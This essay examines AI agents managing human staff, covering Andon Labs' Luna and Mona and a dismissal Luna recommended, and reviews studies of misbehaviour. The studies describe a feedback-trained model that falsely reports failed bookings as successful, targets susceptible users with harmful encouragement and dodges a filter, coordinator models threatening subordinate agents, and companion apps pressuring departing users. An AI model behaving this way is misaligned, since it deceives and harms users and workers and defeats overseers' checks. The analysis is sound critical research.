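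Applicants had reason to care whether an AI would manage them, since Jago and colleagues found that people felt worse about jobs run mainly by algorithms. Someone who would have refused such a job may learn about the AI manager only after turning down another offer. She then has to quit or put up with it, and neither is good for retention. Luna also rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no experience in shops, though they were probably the applicants least likely to mind an AI manager.

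### A lost rota and 120 eggs

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

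Luna's instructions put no pressure on the employee that day, but they still interfered with two psychological needs. The employee presumably knew how to sell a mug but wasn't allowed to. The concern in studies of algorithmic management is mostly about software that controls too much, whereas here the trouble came from reserving a power for software that then stopped working.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants and made job offers by itself. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.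 The baristas began displaying its strangest orders to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

The shelf suggests that a bad AI manager can bring people together. The baristas could prove they knew more about running a café than Mona did, and they had a joke to share. But Mona's mistakes did them little harm. They would be less likely to laugh if Mona had misjudged their work or forgotten to pay them.

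### How a worker lost a job

In July 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs announced this in August and called it the first known case of a language model acting as a manager and making the final decision to dismiss someone. But the published accounts of the logs show that people played a large part in the decision.

| Stage | People at Andon Labs | Luna |
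|---|---|---|
| Before the worker started | | Wrote a handbook: three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days bring a formal warning, and further ones dismissal |
| The following months | Spoke to the worker several times in person | Lost track of the handbook, gave warnings and arranged training, but took no contractual action |
| The review | Told Luna to find the handbook and judge whether the worker was still a good fit | Noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning |
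| The decision | Told Luna that earlier talks had not helped | Recommended dismissal and advised that a person should break the news |
| The dismissal | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | |

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, blamed Luna's limited working memory. A language model works from the text it is currently given, so an agent that runs for months has to store most of its past elsewhere and look it up. Luna had the rule but did not look it up. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the case, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

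Luna first recommended what its handbook prescribed. As Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports, it moved to dismissal only after further prompting from the people overseeing it. They may have been right to tell it about the earlier talks, since a manager needs to know about them. But they had asked whether the worker was still a good fit, and then supplied a fact that pointed towards dismissal. A model that tends to agree with its overseers might have reached the same conclusion on weaker grounds.

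Andon Labs could test this in a way that isn't possible with a human manager. It could return a copy of Luna to the moment before that second message and run the decision 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If the copies that didn't get the message recommended a warning every time, the people at Andon Labs would have had more influence on the outcome than the announcement suggests.

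In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court objected that human reviewers had hardly affected the software's decisions. At Andon Market, people seem to have affected the decision more than the software did. An ordinary company could use such an arrangement to fire someone it already wanted to fire, and say that the AI had decided.

### An easy boss

Petersson said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME magazine's report, adds that Luna had told staff not to worry too much about being late. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one of the remaining employees said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him; he had found his former colleague unreliable and worried more that the shop was not making money.

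Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, by contrast, says employees called reporting to an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". With so few staff, both accounts could be accurate and come from different people. Neither shows how employees in general would feel.

A lenient manager doesn't necessarily support workers. Someone late for 17 of 23 shifts would, at a steady rate, have been late three times after about four shifts. A formal warning at that point would have shown the worker that the rule would be enforced, while there was still plenty of time to change. Instead, Luna let most of the late arrivals pass, and the worker lost the job after a single review. When a manager ignores someone who doesn't turn up, reliable colleagues also suffer and may leave.

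Luna's management may also have cost the shop money, though rent could explain most of the drop in its balance. The balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, which Petersson blamed partly on lenient management. Rent is $7,500 a month, so if Luna paid it from that account, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $38,814 drop, and late openings could account for only a little of it.

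### Would another model be as gentle?

Luna's behaviour may reflect how Anthropic trains Claude rather than how language models manage in general. What Luna did broadly matched its April blog post, in which it wrote that it could technically dismiss people but "wouldn't do it lightly", and that it would first work with anyone who was struggling.

*coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, an experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared models from several companies as coordinators of other AI agents, with no stated authority over them. When the subordinates did not deliver, the coordinators could escalate from milder steps, such as reframing the task, to criticising the subordinates' competence and threatening their existence. Anthropic's two models made such threats in one of 60 conversations, while the four models from other companies did so in 89 of 120 (74%).

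The subordinates were programs, and a model may write differently when it knows it is addressing a person. The basic version of the experiment also relied on the models to report their own escalation. Even so, the difference between companies is large enough to justify repeating the test with human workers. The earlier experiment with GPT-3 can't replace that test, because it gave the model no real choice about how to manage people.

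Staff may not work under the same model for long either. Reports on the dismissal disagree about whether Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December a screen in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2 and the sum $26,247.21. If that sum is the balance, the losses have continued. The employees' boss has kept the same name and email address, but its judgment may have changed suddenly.

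In a TIME interview quoted by LobsterBlog, Petersson said that companies increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and to follow goals", and he expects that trend to continue. Luna's goal was profit, which it pursued rather badly. A more capable model whose goal depended directly on people's behaviour could manage differently.

### Training a model to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It talked to users played by other language models, and each conversation could earn a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and the researchers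 then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

The study used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings. In one, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor feedback when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

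The researchers then made most users sensible, so that only a small minority still approved of harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement, even when they were just 2% of all users, and gave everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, as long as something set the users apart.

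A calculation with invented approval rates shows why the other 98% offer no protection.

| How the model replies | Approval from sensible users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement to everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Good advice to most, encouragement to the susceptible | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

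If the model had to treat all users alike, it would have to be honest to keep the majority's approval. Once it can tell users apart, it can exploit a minority without losing that approval. The company would see approval rise by 1.2 points and might take that for a small improvement in quality.

### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this helped little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead steer users away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect. Similarly, a delivery company that blocked false forecasts of demand might end up with a system that sent true ones only on busy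 nights.

Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem in the trained models. The most harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and with 2% of users susceptible the difference disappeared. An employer who buys a model with good safety scores therefore can't assume it will stay safe after further training on the company's own staff.

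Reading the model's reasons was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let a model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by saying it was for the user's own good. A manager trained this way might record that a rider needs the money and should hear about the late orders, and an auditor reading the note would probably approve of it. Williams and colleagues also caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the same caution applies to Luna's explanation of its job advertisements.

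The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers built each situation so that harmful replies would earn approval from at least some people, and they considered one of the four situations unrealistic. They found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to about three times as large. But when they tried to train over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Keeping a worker for months is an even longer task, though the researchers expected manipulation to become more effective as training methods improved.

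### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, already have a business reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user wants to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the apps' replies to the goodbyes.

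PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a mental well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user and hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

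The audit can't show where these replies came from. A company may have trained its model to prolong conversations, written instructions for its characters, or used a model that had learned clingy dialogue from fiction. Flourish shows that an app can work without such replies.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye, got one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people saw the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in an imagined app and said whether they would stop using it. The table combines the results of both experiments.

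| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

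All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that figure is so high because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. The reply that held people longest kept them 82 seconds longer.

The hook worked through curiosity, and anger led people to send more messages in reply to the manipulative goodbyes. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read a sample of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed a little longer out of politeness. In a third experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it did not depend on much of a relationship.

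Guilt did not explain any of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues had thought it might not, because guilt usually needs an established bond and the participants had only just started talking to the chatbot. A worker who has dealt with the same AI manager every day for a year might respond differently.

### From users to workers

A model trained to keep people at work could plausibly pick up similar habits. Logging off is comparable to saying goodbye to a companion chatbot, and in 2017 Uber's app was already responding to it with an earnings target. That message was a template, but a language model could write a new one for each driver, using what it knew about her rent, her teammates or her time in the job. She might also be less willing to ignore it than a companion chatbot's plea, because she could suspect that refusing would affect her next order.

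There are also reasons for doubt. Answering a chatbot takes seconds, but another delivery might take half an hour on a wet road. Even Galaxy Zoo's well-timed messages did not keep volunteers on the site longer. Workers would also see such messages every night and could compare theirs with their colleagues', so the effect might wear off. No trial with real workers has tested a language model trained this way.

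What the model learned would depend on how the company defined retention. If the company counted minutes after an attempt to log off, all five manipulative replies in the table would seem effective. If it counted who was still there three months later, training would probably discourage pleading and threats, which greatly increased people's wish to leave. But training could still preserve the hook, which gained the most time, caused the least resentment and did not increase people's wish to leave.

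A company could test for this before letting such a model manage anyone. Williams and colleagues showed one of their trained models two users who differed only in character, and it gave good advice to one and harmful encouragement to the other. An auditor could do the same with two invented riders who have the same shift, earnings and nearby orders, but one has savings and the other is behind on her rent. If the model wished the first a good night and told the second about one more order, the auditor would have found the targeting without having to establish the model's intent.
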